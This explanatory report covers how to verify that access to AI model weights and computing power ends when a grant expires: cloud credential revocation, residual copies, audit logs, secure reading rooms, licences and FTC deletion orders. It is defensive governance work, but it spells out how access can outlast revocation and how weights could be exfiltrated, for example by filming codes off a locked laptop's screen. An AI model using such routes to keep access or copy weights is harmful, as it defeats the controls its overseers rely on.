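# Verifying that access to AI model weights or computing power ends when authorisation expires

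## What has to end when authorisation expires, and what counts as proof

Governments and AI companies often grant access to a restricted AI model, or to a large amount of computing power, for a fixed period or on conditions that they can later withdraw. That period or condition is the authorisation term. Verifying the end of access means gathering evidence that the user no longer has what the grant allowed, and someone other than the user must be able to check that evidence. The subject is young and draws on computer security, contract and export law, and chip design. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a study for the Royal United Services Institute (a British defence think tank), Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) found no shared international standard even for granting outsiders access to the most capable models.

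In an invented case, a developer lets an outside evaluator, a firm of a dozen people that tests models for dangerous abilities, use an unreleased model for 90 days, from 1 March to 17:00 on 29 May. Four of the firm's staff get accounts, and a cloud company rents the firm 64 AI chips for the same period. For six weeks the staff send questions to the model over the internet. Then they start testing the model's inner workings, and the developer copies the model itself onto the rented machines. Ninety days is long but plausible. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) sorts evaluators' access into three levels and proposes more than 20 business days for the deepest.

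In mid-April the developer copies a file of model weights, the numbers that the model learned in training. Anyone with that file and suitable hardware can run the model without asking anyone. A trillion weights at one byte each take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Before April the firm had only hosted access, meaning that its staff sent requests to a model on the developer's systems and received answers. The most basic form of hosted access is black-box access, in which evaluators see the model's outputs but none of its internals. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes black-box access as typical of most outside evaluations today. From April the firm also has transferred weights, meaning weights on a machine that the user or a third party controls. The 64 chips are a compute allocation, a stated amount of computing for a stated period. These chips aren't tied to this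 model, so the allocation can end on time while the weights remain elsewhere, or the weights can be deleted on time while access to the chips continues.

Someone has to keep an access register, a list of who may use what and until when. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Position Paper*, break model access into a group of users, a part of the model and a permitted kind of use. Adding a start date and an end date to these gives one entry in the register.

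### What can outlast the term

At 17:00 on 29 May the developer disables the four accounts. The grantor's act of withdrawing access is revocation. The user's side of the ending (stopping use, returning equipment, deleting copies) is relinquishment. On the morning of 30 May, any of the following may still be around:

- An account or key that nobody switched off. In week three an engineer made a key for an overnight test script, and it never reached the access register.
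- A session that somebody opened before the deadline and that is still running.
- Copies of the weights: the file on the rented machines, a nightly backup of it, a compressed version that one engineer made to fit on fewer chips.
- Models made from the model. A fine-tuned model is the original with some extra training. A distilled model is a separate one that learned from the original's answers, and making it takes no weights at all, only a large store of saved answers.
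- What the staff have learned, such as which phrasings get past the safeguards or how the developer trained the model.

Accounts, keys and sessions sit on the grantor's own systems or its supplier's, so the grantor can end them without the user's help, but temporary credentials complicate this. Suppose an engineer at the firm logged in to the rented machines at 16:30. On AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, such a log-in can give the user a temporary credential. AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* gives its lifetime as 15 minutes to 36 hours, with a default of 12 hours. At the default, the engineer could keep working until 04:30 the next morning. An administrator can cut off access sooner by removing the permissions behind the credential, because AWS checks them at every request, though the change may take a few minutes to take effect.

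Disabling the engineer's log-in blocks new log-ins but leaves the open session running. According to AWS's *Revoke user access*, an administrator who disables the log-in first can no longer stop the session from the same console, and has to re-enable the user, stop the session and disable the user again. The blocking rule must then stay in place for at least 12 hours, or a session that is still active regains its permissions. Long-term keys have to be dealt with separately, because the rule in AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* blocks temporary credentials by their time of issue and does not affect requests made with a long-term key. Someone who reports revoking access at 17:00 may therefore have disabled the log-in but not ended the session, or done both and left the overnight script with access.

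Once the weights have reached a machine outside the developer's control, the developer depends on whoever runs that machine to delete them, along with any backups and compressed versions. The same goes for a fine-tuned model, unless it was fine-tuned on the developer's servers, where the developer can delete it. A residual copy is any copy of the weights, or of a model derived from them, that remains after the authorisation expires. A user with only hosted access could still create one by distillation, which means training another model on the original's outputs. According to Hurel and colleagues, OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have distilled OpenAI's models through large-scale automated querying. An evaluator's transcripts could in principle be used the same way. Neither side can erase what staff have learned, and a contract can do little more than forbid them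 to use or repeat it.

Hurel and colleagues, who drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, use the term "access persistence" for cases where third-party access remains active after the authorised period and an adversary exploits it. Their remedies are mostly routine: credentials that expire automatically, regular checks of who still has access, offboarding checklists, expiry clauses, and a search for dormant accounts. They make the developer responsible for automatic expiry, and the developer and evaluator jointly responsible for the rest. It is hard to say how often the problem occurs. Their one example is a contractor's folder that was accessible to outsiders, but it involves no expired authorisation and no evidence of misuse. They describe their severity ratings as indicative.

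They rate access persistence as a high risk for computing infrastructure, where they consider access "hardest to detect and revoke", but as not applicable to read access to the weights. A copied file falls under model theft instead, where the contractual remedy is a duty to destroy data. This distinction seems right, because someone who has kept the file no longer depends on access that anyone could revoke.

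### Who holds the asset and who can end access

The evaluator's case combines two or three arrangements that more often occur separately. The table sets out six, as they usually work.

| Arrangement | Who holds the asset | Who can end access | Evidence that the ending leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public interface | The developer | The developer alone | Account and key records, and refused requests after the deadline, all in the developer's hands |
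| Contractor's environment | The developer keeps the weights; the contractor runs the accounts or machines that reach them | The developer, for the contractor as a whole; the contractor, for each person | The developer's traffic records and the contractor's staff and log-in lists, which ought to match |
| Customer's cloud account | The cloud operator, which keeps its own copy of the model | The cloud operator; the customer, for its own staff | The operator's and the customer's logs; the developer sees what they pass on |
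| Weights on the customer's premises | The customer | The customer | The customer's deletion record or signed statement, and whatever an inspector finds |
| Rented chips | The data-centre operator | The operator | Billing, scheduling and network records, which cover the chips but not files that left earlier |
| Owned chips | The owner | The owner, unless the chip contains a lock | The owner's records, a physical count, perhaps reports from the chips themselves |

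The developer's control shrinks quickly down the first four rows. With a public interface, it can cut off access by itself, as Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, did in June 2026 when it shut off its new Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models after the US government put export controls on them (Masnick, 2026). A contractor adds a second set of people and machines to keep track of. In April 2026 Anthropic was investigating a report that outsiders had used its restricted Mythos model through a vendor's environment (TechRadar, *Mythos accessed by unauthorized users as Anthropic says 'We’re investigating'*).

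Readers are most likely to misjudge the row for the customer's cloud account, because to the customer it feels like any other hosted service. Amazon Bedrock, through which AWS customers use models from several makers, copies each maker's software into accounts that AWS staff run. AWS's *Data protection* states that the makers cannot enter those accounts and so see neither the logs nor the customers' prompts. A maker who wants proof that one customer's use has stopped presumably has to get it from AWS or the customer. However, AWS's *Data retention* explains that under one setting, which certain models require, AWS may retain data and share it with the maker.

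The clearest public statement about models that run on a network the customer controls comes from a lawsuit. Anthropic told a US appeals court in April 2026 that once the Pentagon has deployed its model, the company has no visibility into it and no "kill switch", as Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported. Associated Press' *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon's claims about its control over AI technology* (2026) reports that Anthropic wanted to show it could not tamper with the system, because the government had labelled the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant to protect against sabotage. Anthropic therefore had an interest in making this claim, though the claim is also what one would expect of software on a classified network.

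The lock in the last row is offline licensing, a proposal under which a chip would stop or slow down unless it received a new signed licence.

### Three kinds of claim

Suppose a regulator asks the developer on 1 June for proof that the evaluator's access has ended. The developer might say "we revoked the key at 17:00", "our log contains every use of the model", or "no copy of the weights remains". These are different kinds of claim and each needs different evidence, though people tend to treat them as stronger and weaker versions of one assurance.

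The claim that the developer revoked a key concerns a single act at a specific place and time. A time-stamped log entry supports the claim, and it is easy to test by sending a request with the old key after the recorded time and checking whether it fails. However, this test covers only that key.

A log with no entries after the deadline is evidence that use stopped only if any use would have produced an entry. If the log is complete, reconciliation, which compares the access register with the logs of actual use, will reveal the forgotten overnight script, because the log will show a request at 02:00 on 30 May from a key that isn't in the register. If some requests can reach the model without being logged, reconciliation may find no discrepancy even though use continued. A checker therefore has to examine how the system is built as well as the log entries. The checker also needs to know what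 the log records. AWS offers a zero-retention mode that writes no requests or responses to durable storage, and it recommends that customers set up a separate service that logs account activity. A customer using both might be able to show that calls stopped on 29 May but not what the earlier calls contained.

The claim that no copy remains is the hardest to support, because no event proves it. Copying a file leaves the original intact, so nobody can confirm that all the weights have been returned by counting them, as the cloud company can with its 64 chips. An inspector who searches a hundred machines and finds no copy has learned only about those machines. Even an honest firm's word doesn't settle the question, because the firm may have forgotten a backup.

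Research on deleting training data meets the same obstacle. The system in *Unlearning at Scale* (2025) removes chosen texts from the store that it uses to rebuild a language model, and the paper claims only that this store is clean. It leaves open whether the texts survive in backups, caches, saved intermediate versions or other copies. The same logic applies to model weights. Kembery and colleagues warn that downloadable models can spread worldwide "with no way to retract them". A narrower release may have the same problem. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026), which concerns personal data inside models, counts weights among the releases that nobody can withdraw, even when the recipient is a single known partner.

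A partial solution is to keep the weights, from the start, only on machines where every outgoing transfer passes through one logged gate. If the log is complete and shows no unaccounted-for copies leaving, then none exist elsewhere. Completeness is a strong assumption, since someone may have plugged in a drive, but a checker can examine the gate without having to search every disk in the world, which would be impossible. In the invented case, the developer could have set this up in mid-April, before the file moved.

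### What the evidence is made of

A log is a time-stamped list of events. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, defines an audit log as a log kept so that people can later verify a system's security properties. An audit trail is the wider set of time-stamped records from which an outsider can reconstruct who had access and when that access ended.

An encryption key is a secret number that turns a scrambled file back into a readable one. If the evaluator holds only scrambled weights and the developer holds the key, the developer can make the file useless by withholding the key. Any copy that somebody unscrambled and saved earlier would still be usable.

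A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file of any size. NIST, the US standards agency, asks that with an approved hash function it be infeasible to work back from a hash to an input that produces it, or to find two different inputs with the same hash. Matching hashes therefore show that two files are identical, but hashes are poor for finding copies, because changing a single weight gives a different hash. The engineer's compressed version would not match the original. Hashes can also protect a log if each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. Altering an entry then breaks the chain from that point on, which can be detected if someone outside holds a recent hash to compare. This makes the log tamper-evident, but it cannot reveal an event that nobody logged.

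A digital signature is a number that the signer computes from a document using a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that text. A signed deletion certificate therefore proves who stated that the deletion took place, but not whether it did.

In remote attestation, a chip produces a signed report of the machine's hardware and the software running on it, and a distant party checks the signature. Such a report could give the developer good grounds to believe that a rented machine is no longer running its model. But the report covers only that machine at that moment, so it can't show whether a backup on a different machine has been deleted.

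### Where people disagree

Four approaches aim to turn these tools into something a grantor can rely on. The first keeps the weights on the provider's systems, so that there is little to delete. The second accepts that users will hold copies and relies on contracts, deletion certificates and the threat of legal penalties. The third would build expiry into keys and chips, so that the file or hardware stops being usable unless somebody renews permission. The fourth would make data-centre operators answerable for the computing they rent out. Sceptics of all four think that confirming that access has ended is either impossible or not worthwhile.

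Much of the argument is about three questions. Can a grantor completely cut off the people who should lose access without cutting off anyone else? Can anyone show that no copy of the weights remains? Who checks the logs, when the party that keeps them usually has something to lose from a bad result?

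## The case for keeping weights on the provider's systems

A provider can avoid most of the problem by never handing over the weights. Suppose the evaluator in the invented case had worked only through the developer's servers for all 90 days. At 17:00 on 29 May, the developer would have ended access by refusing further requests, and the evaluator would have had no copy of the weights to delete. In its strict form, the argument is that nobody can confirm expiry under any other arrangement, because only under this one does the provider itself end access and log that it has done so.

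Keeping weights on the provider's systems makes it easier to verify that access has ended, largely because there is less to search. The provider has to check only the accounts, keys, open sessions and partner connections that lead into one system it runs, rather than every disk the user could have reached. It may overlook a route into the system, but it can list the routes and test each one. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of safeguards for US federal computer systems, makes the same point about data in general: organisations "can only directly protect information when it resides within the system". RAND, a US research organisation, warned in a 2024 report that a thief who obtains the weights gains a "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse them".

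Hosting also lets the provider correct mistakes. If it discovers that an overnight script's key still works after authorisation has expired, it can disable the key that day and look up what the script did in the meantime. It has no equivalent remedy if somebody has kept a copy of the weights. This is probably the best argument for hosting, since it doesn't assume that the provider gets everything right. The stricter claim that only hosting lets a provider end access through an act it can log is weaker. A provider can also log that it has withheld a decryption key, though it no longer controls the encrypted file.

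### The life of a grant

The provider starts preparing to end access long before the end date, by checking who is asking for access and why. OpenAI vets security researchers before they may use more permissive versions of its models, which Hurel and colleagues cite as an example of access based on identity and trust. NIST requires that someone approve each new account and that access be based on a valid authorisation and an intended use. A written record of the intended use helps whoever later decides on an extension, because they need to know what the evaluator was supposed to finish.

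The provider then records in the access register the four people allowed access, the model, the planned tests, and the access period, which runs from 1 March to 17:00 on 29 May. It issues credentials that last for hours, and its systems replace them only while the register entry is current. If an administrator forgets to revoke access, a short-lived credential soon stops working on its own, whereas a permanent key works until somebody remembers to disable it. The automatic replacement has to stop at the end date. Extending the grant should require a new decision by a named person, because if the software extends every grant that is still in use, the end dates have no effect.

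People also leave in the middle of a term. Suppose one of the four engineers resigns on 20 April. NIST's rule on personnel termination, reproduced in Cloudaware's *PS-4 Personnel Termination (L)(M)(H)*, requires the organisation to disable the person's access within a set time, revoke every credential, hold an exit interview and recover equipment. Open Security Architecture, which also reproduces the rule, notes that organisations sometimes consider disabling accounts before they tell the person of the dismissal. But the developer isn't the engineer's employer and won't hear of the resignation unless the firm reports it. NIST's account rules require organisations to notify account managers within a set time when a user leaves or no longer needs access. The developer would presumably have to write that duty into its contract with the firm.

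The system should disable accounts automatically on the end date. NIST wants temporary accounts to end after a predefined period "rather than at the convenience of the system administrator". Open sessions must be handled separately. NIST notes that a person removed from a group by an administrator may keep access to a file until they next try to open it, and that organisations need another method if revocation must be immediate. This delay hardly matters in an ordinary chat, because each prompt is a new request that the server can refuse. But an AI agent may work for hours on one instruction, and if the server checks permission only at the start, the agent may carry on long after authorisation expires.

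The provider also has to notify anyone who passes on its access, such as cloud platforms and contractors, and ask them to cut off the customer and confirm that they have done so.

The last step is to check the logs. NIST's rules call for automatic audit records whenever someone creates, changes, enables, disables or removes an account. Its catalogue has separate controls for time stamps, protecting audit records, how long to keep them, and logging across several organisations. A provider that sells through resellers will need cross-organisation logging, because each reseller holds part of the record.

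### How quickly access has to end

NIST sets no deadlines for any of this. Its SP 800-53 catalogue leaves an "organization-defined time period" for each provider to fill in, so a provider could give itself 30 days to disable expired accounts and still comply. The current release, 5.2.0 of August 2025, hasn't changed this. NIST's *Public Comments on SP 800-53 Controls* lists three new controls and one revised control, none in the access-control or audit families.

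Other bodies have set specific time limits. FedRAMP, the US programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies, allows four hours to disable the access of someone whose employment ends, according to Cloudaware's copy of its requirements. An older FedRAMP rule, listed in Microsoft's *Configure identity access controls to meet FedRAMP High Impact level*, allows one hour for a user who poses a significant risk. Microsoft also lists an older rule that requires temporary accounts to be disabled 24 hours after their last use, but FedRAMP no longer sets a period for that control. Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *AC-2(3) Account Management* allows 24 hours to disable an expired account and classes an account as inactive after 180 days.

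The starting point of a time limit probably matters more than its length. Under a rule that closes an account 24 hours after its last use, a script that sends a request every few hours can keep the account open indefinitely. For a grant with an end date, the limit has to run from that date.

CSF Tools' *AC-2(3): Disable Accounts* places the rule on expired accounts only in NIST's moderate and high baselines, the sets of controls for systems where a breach would do more serious harm. A provider could therefore follow the low baseline without adopting the rule. A regulator who hears that a provider "follows NIST" has learned little about how fast access ends, and should ask how many hours the provider allows for ending it and what event starts the count.

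Guidance written specifically for AI is less detailed on this point. Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool*, set out safeguards for each phase of an AI system's life. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, which is part of that guide, lists six controls for weights in a deployed system. One is to store the weights on secure servers instead of local devices, and another is to restrict access by role and privilege. The other four concern encryption, and one of these also limits access to authorised staff. This advice favours hosting, but none of the six controls deals with expiry or revocation, so a team could follow the list exactly and still leave a former contractor's role active.

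NIST is adapting its own catalogue to AI, and the work will cover model weights. So far NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* offers a concept paper and an annotated outline for predictive AI. (The "super intelligence" in the title comes from a September 2026 executive order that replaced the term "artificial intelligence" in federal use.)

### Reconciling the register with the logs

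In a hypothetical example, a provider has 200 authorised organisations in its register. On 1 June an analyst lists every credential the provider's systems would accept that day and finds 1,450, about seven per organisation. Of these, 38 belong to expired grants, and the log records successful requests from 5 of the 38 after their grants had expired.

| Figure | What it proves | What it can miss |
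|---|---|---|
| 200 authorised organisations | The register holds 200 current grants | Whether the approvals were sound; the customers behind a reseller that counts as one organisation |
| 1,450 live credentials | The provider's systems would accept these credentials today | How many people use them; credentials that a cloud platform issued; sessions already open |
| 38 past their end date | Automatic disabling failed, or hasn't run yet, in 38 cases | Credentials with a wrong end date, or with no entry in the register |
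| 5 used since | At least five credentials gave access after authorisation had ended | Who used them; requests that the log didn't record; former users on somebody else's credential |

The analyst should sort the 38 credentials by how long ago they expired. If 30 of them expired the previous evening and the provider allows itself 24 hours to disable them, only eight break its rule. The proportion, 2.6% of 1,450, is less informative, because a single working credential is enough to query a model all day. The log shows no use of the other 33, which is reassuring only if the log is complete, and the analyst should disable them either way.

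A search by end date can't find a credential that has no end date, so the analyst also needs to look up every live credential's owner in the register. Suppose 1,405 credentials match a current grant, 38 match an expired one, and seven match nothing. A key like the one behind the evaluator's overnight script would be among those seven. The number of credentials to disable then rises from 38 to 45, and the analyst has to recount how many were used since expiry, because the earlier count of five left out the seven.

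Shared accounts pass both comparisons even when one of their users is no longer authorised. Suppose a university lab with a current grant shares one key among twelve people, and one of them moves to a company whose own grant ended in May. If she keeps using the lab's key, her requests use a live credential belonging to an authorised organisation, so nothing in the register or the log looks wrong. NIST warns about the lack of accountability in shared accounts and requires organisations to have a process for changing a shared password or key when somebody leaves the group. It also has a control for monitoring unusual use, such as log-ins at odd hours or from new places, and acknowledges that collecting this data creates a privacy risk. Giving each person a separate credential is a better fix. It would raise the number of credentials well above 1,450, so a high count isn't a bad sign in itself.

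A day after disabling the 45, the analyst runs both comparisons again. Every live credential should now have a current grant. If a forgotten script is still trying to connect, the log should also contain its refused requests. Those refusals are better evidence than an empty log because they show that the block worked and that the log was recording. They are still the provider's own records, which it could alter without detection unless the log is tamper-evident.

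### What users can still take away

Reconciliation is about who can reach the model. It has nothing to say about what users took away while their access was valid, and here the framework by Hurel and colleagues is more useful. They sort the security risks of letting outside evaluators in under seven headings:

- model theft
- capability reconstruction, which means learning enough about how the developer built a model to make a similar one
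- model manipulation
- jailbreaks, meaning ways past the safeguards
- accidental exposure
- credential compromise
- access persistence

They treat weaponisation, the use of a model to do real harm, as a possible outcome of the other risks. Their Access–Risk Matrix pairs these risks with the kinds of access an evaluator might have, from sending queries to working on the computing infrastructure. They rate most combinations as high, medium or low. A high rating means the attack would be significantly harder without that kind of access.

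The risk ratings somewhat favour hosting. Model theft is rated a high risk where evaluators can read the weights and a medium risk where they can only send queries. Distillation keeps the second rating from being low. Access persistence is also a medium risk for query-only access, because a user with lasting access can extract information gradually. It becomes a high risk where an evaluator can modify the model or reach the tools and outside systems connected to it. A developer that hosts a model but lets evaluators fine-tune it should therefore take more care over the end date than one that allows only queries.

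They therefore include time-bound access among their basic principles, along with giving each user the least privilege the work requires. They also suggest a fixed window for attempts to break the safeguards. A shorter term reduces the distillation risk by leaving less time to collect answers, and it also reduces the number of forgotten accounts. They also recommend environments from which users cannot export anything.

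The matrix's ratings are based on published research, reported incidents and expert consultation, and Hurel and colleagues ask for real-world data to test them. Google, which develops and sells hosted models, supported the project, though Hurel and colleagues state that the paper's views don't necessarily represent Google's.

Hosting the weights does little to control the knowledge people take with them when they leave. RAND observes in a report on algorithmic insights (the know-how behind a model) that a developer can centralise its weights on secured servers, but the insights are also in documents and people's heads. They can leak through a conversation or a glance at a screen.

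### Secure reading rooms

Evaluators also object to hosting, because questions and answers don't show them how the model works inside. Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish argue in an opinion piece that this makes a good audit impossible. Tests from outside tend to be shallow and unreliable at finding the inputs that make a model fail. Research on a model's internal workings is almost impossible without gradients, which measure how a small change in each weight would change the result.

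Volkov and colleagues also take the danger of sharing weights seriously. In January 2024 a model that the French company Mistral had shared with a few other companies leaked, apparently through an employee of one of them. Meta meant to release LLaMA gradually to researchers, but the model appeared on the message board 4chan a week after its announcement. An auditor with a copy of the weights would pose much the same risk, although Volkov and colleagues acknowledge that neither leak came from an audit.

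One proposal is to have the auditor examine the weights in a secure room like those that intelligence agencies and the nuclear industry already use for sensitive documents, known in the United States as SCIFs (sensitive compartmented information facilities). The auditor hands over their phone and belongings at the door and works in a room shielded against sound and radio signals. Guards control the entrance, and staff regularly inspect the room for devices left behind. Inside, the auditor can examine everything, including the weights, but can't carry storage devices or paper in or out. To end access on 29 May, the provider stops admitting the auditor. The provider's evidence would be the door records and the inspections, and it would have no outside copy to look for.

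Volkov and colleagues also describe a cheaper version, a locked-down laptop that only connects to the company's research system. It has no USB port, printer connection or video output, so information can leave only through the screen. Someone who copied out a terabyte of weights by hand at ten characters a second would need about 3,000 years. If a user could get the laptop to show the weights as machine-readable codes of about 3 kilobytes each, at 30 codes a second, filming the screen would take around 130 days. That is only about 40 days longer than the evaluator's 90-day term, and compressing the weights would shorten it. In the secure room, the auditor has no phone to film with. For the laptop, Volkov and colleagues suggest software that monitors for unusual activity and lets the company lock the machine remotely. The same remote lock could end access at 17:00 on the last day.

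Nobody seems to know yet what secure rooms would cost. Volkov and colleagues believe they could easily pay for themselves in AI hubs and universities, perhaps by sharing rooms that already exist, but leave the calculation for later. They don't know whether auditors would lose 20% of their productivity or work ten times more slowly. Each room would also need enough computing power to run a frontier model, or a link to it. If the developer had had a secure room within reach, the four evaluators could have worked there for a few weeks, and the transfer to the rented machines in mid-April would have been unnecessary. A secure room wouldn't help a customer who needs to run the model every day on a classified network, where the weights have to be on the customer's own machines.

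## The case for relying on contracts, certificates and law once weights are handed over

Some users outside classified networks also need to run a model on their own machines. Privacy rules may keep a hospital's records inside its own building, so the model has to run there too. An evaluator studying a model's inner workings may need the weights for longer than any reading room is available. And some customers see the developer's power to cut them off as a risk, because a dispute with the supplier could stop their planning software in the middle of an operation.

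For these users, the argument goes, the workable method is the one governments already use for other dangerous things that private firms hold, such as weapon designs, pathogens and opioids. Regulators cannot inspect every place these are kept, so the state licenses the holder, makes a named person answerable, requires records and punishes breaches. A contract can also cover copies that a lock on the original file cannot, by defining "copy" to include an engineer's compressed version, a fine-tuned model and a model distilled from saved answers. This depends on the contract's wording, and the terms that AI companies publish lack detail.

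### What two published licences require

Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) covers weights that anyone may download after accepting its terms. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) contain a section on "Licensed Materials", meaning software and data that customers install on their own systems. *Licensed Materials Termination and Deletion Obligation*, a page from ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms, dates the section to a change recorded on 2 June 2026.

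| | Meta, Llama 3.2 | OpenAI, Licensed Materials |
|---|---|---|
| When permission ends | No fixed date. Meta may end it for a breach, and it ends automatically if the user sues claiming that Llama infringes the user's rights | At the end of the customer's term, or on written notice |
| What the user must do | "delete and cease use of the Llama Materials", which include trained weights | "permanently delete the Licensed Materials and all copies thereof" |
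| Deadline | None | None |
| Models made from the original | The user owns them, and the deletion clause doesn't mention them | The customer may not modify the materials, and the deletion clause doesn't mention modified versions |
| Certificate or sworn statement | None | None |
| Licensor's right to inspect | None | None |

Neither document was written for a 90-day loan of an unreleased model. Meta's weights are public, so a user who loses permission could find another copy in minutes. OpenAI's definition covers "data, and/or other works", which is broad enough to include weights but doesn't name them. It also allows use only with OpenAI's online services, which suggests software that connects to them more than a model that runs on its own. Contracts that a developer negotiates with a government or an evaluator may well be stricter, but they are rarely public.

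Meta's wording is weakest on derived models. Some fine-tuning leaves the original weights alone and adds a small extra file. A user whose permission ends would have to delete the original, and the extra file is of little use without it. Other fine-tuning changes all the weights slightly. The user owns the result, subject to Meta's ownership of the original. The licence doesn't make clear whether that result is still a "portion" of the Llama Materials that the user must delete, so a California court would have to decide. A distilled model contains none of Meta's weights, so the deletion clause probably doesn't cover it at all. The licence only requires anyone who distributes such a model to give it a name beginning with "Llama". Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* has the same termination clause.

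OpenAI's ban on modification avoids some of this, because a customer who makes a modified version has already broken the licence. But outsiders can't tell from the public terms when the duty to delete begins. Under a 2025 copy of OpenAI's general services agreement, each customer's order form sets the term and states whether it renews automatically. A regulator would have to ask for that form and any renewal signed since.

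### What a certificate of destruction proves

A licensor who wants more than a promise can ask for a certificate of destruction, a signed form recording how somebody erased or destroyed a storage device. The main US guidance is NIST's Special Publication 800-88. Its current version, Chandramouli and Hibbard's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025), replaced a 2014 edition in September 2025 and focuses on helping organisations set up an erasure programme. NIST's announcement defines sanitisation as making access to the data "infeasible for a given level of effort", so an erasure that stops a buyer of second-hand drives from recovering the data might not stop a state laboratory. A contract that merely refers to NIST does not specify which of the two the erasure must withstand.

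The 2014 edition included a sample certificate with spaces for the device's make, model and serial number, the erasure method and tool, and how the result was checked. The person who did the erasing signs it, and there is a separate place for whoever validated the work. A completed form is a technician's statement about one device, whereas the duty in a licence covers every copy of a file, wherever it is.

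Suppose the evaluator's 64 chips sit in eight servers, each with its own copy of the weights. A backup store holds another copy and the engineer's laptop holds the compressed version, so ten devices hold the model. In June the firm sends the developer nine flawless certificates, one for each server and one for the backup store. Nobody has lied, because the technician didn't know about the laptop, but a usable copy of the model survives. The certificates would be much stronger evidence alongside a list, kept from the day of the transfer, of every device that had ever held the weights. Someone has to start that list in April, because by June the firm would have to reconstruct it from memory.

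On rented machines, the cloud company owns the disks and won't shred them for one departing customer. The usual alternative is cryptographic erase, which SP 800-88 recognises. The disk holds only encrypted data, and the operator destroys the key. This is quick and leaves the disk usable, but the certificate is then reliable only if the weights never reached the disk unencrypted and nobody kept a copy of the key. The cloud company is better placed than the evaluator to vouch for both. Its signature may also be more credible, since it has less reason to want the model.

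### Orders to delete a model

Regulators have some experience of making companies destroy models. Since 2019 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, has obtained orders requiring companies to delete models trained on data they had unlawfully collected or kept. *The Deletion Remedy* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025), an article in the *North Carolina Law Review*, follows these orders from Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that harvested Facebook users' data, through the photo-storage company Everalbum and Weight Watchers to the pharmacy chain Rite Aid in 2024. The companies had built the models themselves, so no licence was expiring, but the FTC, like the developer in the evaluator's case, had to find out whether another organisation had deleted a model.

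The FTC accused Everalbum of training face recognition on its users' photos while misleading them about it, and of leading them to believe that deactivating an account deleted their photos. Everalbum settled without admitting or denying this. The terms, in the FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order*, are far more detailed than either licence:

- Within 90 days Everalbum had to delete every model "developed in whole or in part" with the users' biometric data, and confirm it in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury.
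- If a law or a pending lawsuit obliged it to keep anything, it had to describe what and why, then delete it and swear a further statement within 30 days after that obligation ended.
- It had to report any sale, merger or bankruptcy filing within 14 days.
- For the 20 years that the order runs, the FTC may demand more sworn reports and copies of records on ten days' notice, and may interview anyone at the company who agrees.
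- Each violation can bring civil penalties.

The duty to report a sale or bankruptcy matters because a liquidator who doesn't know the weights must be deleted may sell a closed firm's servers, backups and laptops.

The company, which had renamed itself Paravision, filed its one-year compliance report in May 2022. It named its chief executive as the person declaring the report true under penalty of perjury. In its only sentence on deletion, Paravision wrote that it had submitted its written statements on time and that they confirmed the deletion. It attached acknowledgements from more than 30 people that they had received the order. The report describes no outside examination of the company's servers, and the order hadn't required one. The FTC therefore had better documentation of who knew about the duty to delete than of whether anyone had carried it out. It could investigate further, and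 the named executive would risk prosecution if the statement was false. This is probably a fair picture of what the law provides when it works normally.

Wilf-Townsend's own concern is fairness. He calls the FTC's wording a "no bad bytes" rule, because any amount of unlawful data would require deleting the whole model. He estimates that the complete works of Shakespeare are about 1.18 million tokens (words or pieces of words), or roughly 0.000009% of the data on which OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4. If using Shakespeare had been unlawful, the FTC's wording would still require OpenAI to delete all of GPT-4. He would have judges first ask how much of a model's value came from the unlawful data. If little of it did, they would then weigh how culpable the company was, whom the deletion would harm, and whether a milder remedy would be enough.

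Anyone drafting a termination clause faces the same problem. Suppose a customer trains a large model, and one part in a thousand of the training text came from the licensed model's answers. A clause covering every model derived "in whole or in part" from the licensed model would require the customer to destroy the whole new model, which gives the customer a strong reason to hide where the text came from. A narrower clause could cover only models that contain the licensed weights or were trained mainly on the licensed model's answers. Customers would then keep some abilities gained from the licensed model, but they would probably report its use more honestly.

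The FTC hasn't always insisted on total deletion. Its 2023 order against the camera maker Ring excused deletion that was "technically infeasible", so anyone checking compliance would also have to test any claim of infeasibility. In its case against Amazon over the Alexa voice assistant the same year, the FTC let Amazon keep its existing models and only barred it from using deleted recordings to build or improve other models.

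The legal basis for ordering model deletion is also untested. When Wilf-Townsend wrote, no court had ruled on it, since the FTC's privacy cases almost always settle. Private claimants have begun to seek deletion too. In its copyright suit against OpenAI, the *New York Times* wants the court to order the destruction of models that incorporate its articles. Wilf-Townsend points out that the winner of a private case could sell the loser permission to keep the model. A deletion order is therefore weak evidence that the model was deleted, and a checker should ask whether the parties made a later deal.

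### What export law adds

Under export law, the state enforces the authorisation, but when a licence expires, the exporter only has to stop sending items under it. The foreign recipient normally keeps what has already arrived, subject to any conditions in the licence. Licences have long been generally valid for four years under the Export Administration Regulations (section 750.7), which govern US exports of civilian technology with military uses. Letting the recipient keep the goods makes sense for a machine tool. With weights, one transfer on the first day delivers everything, so the licence's expiry four years later does not affect the copy abroad unless a condition required the recipient to delete it.

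The record-keeping rules help investigators for a limited time. Section 762.6 requires companies to keep export records for five years from the latest of several events, including the export, any known re-export or diversion, and the end of the transaction. If a developer sends weights abroad in June 2026 and the deal ends in June 2028, it has to keep the records until June 2033. An investigator who finds a stray copy in 2035 may have no records to compare it with.

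Export law also applies inside the United States. Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national there is a "deemed export" to the country of that person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence. If a US company has a licence to show controlled technology to one of its engineers, a foreign national, it must end that engineer's access the day the licence lapses. The company would prove this with the same account and log-in records as for hosted access.

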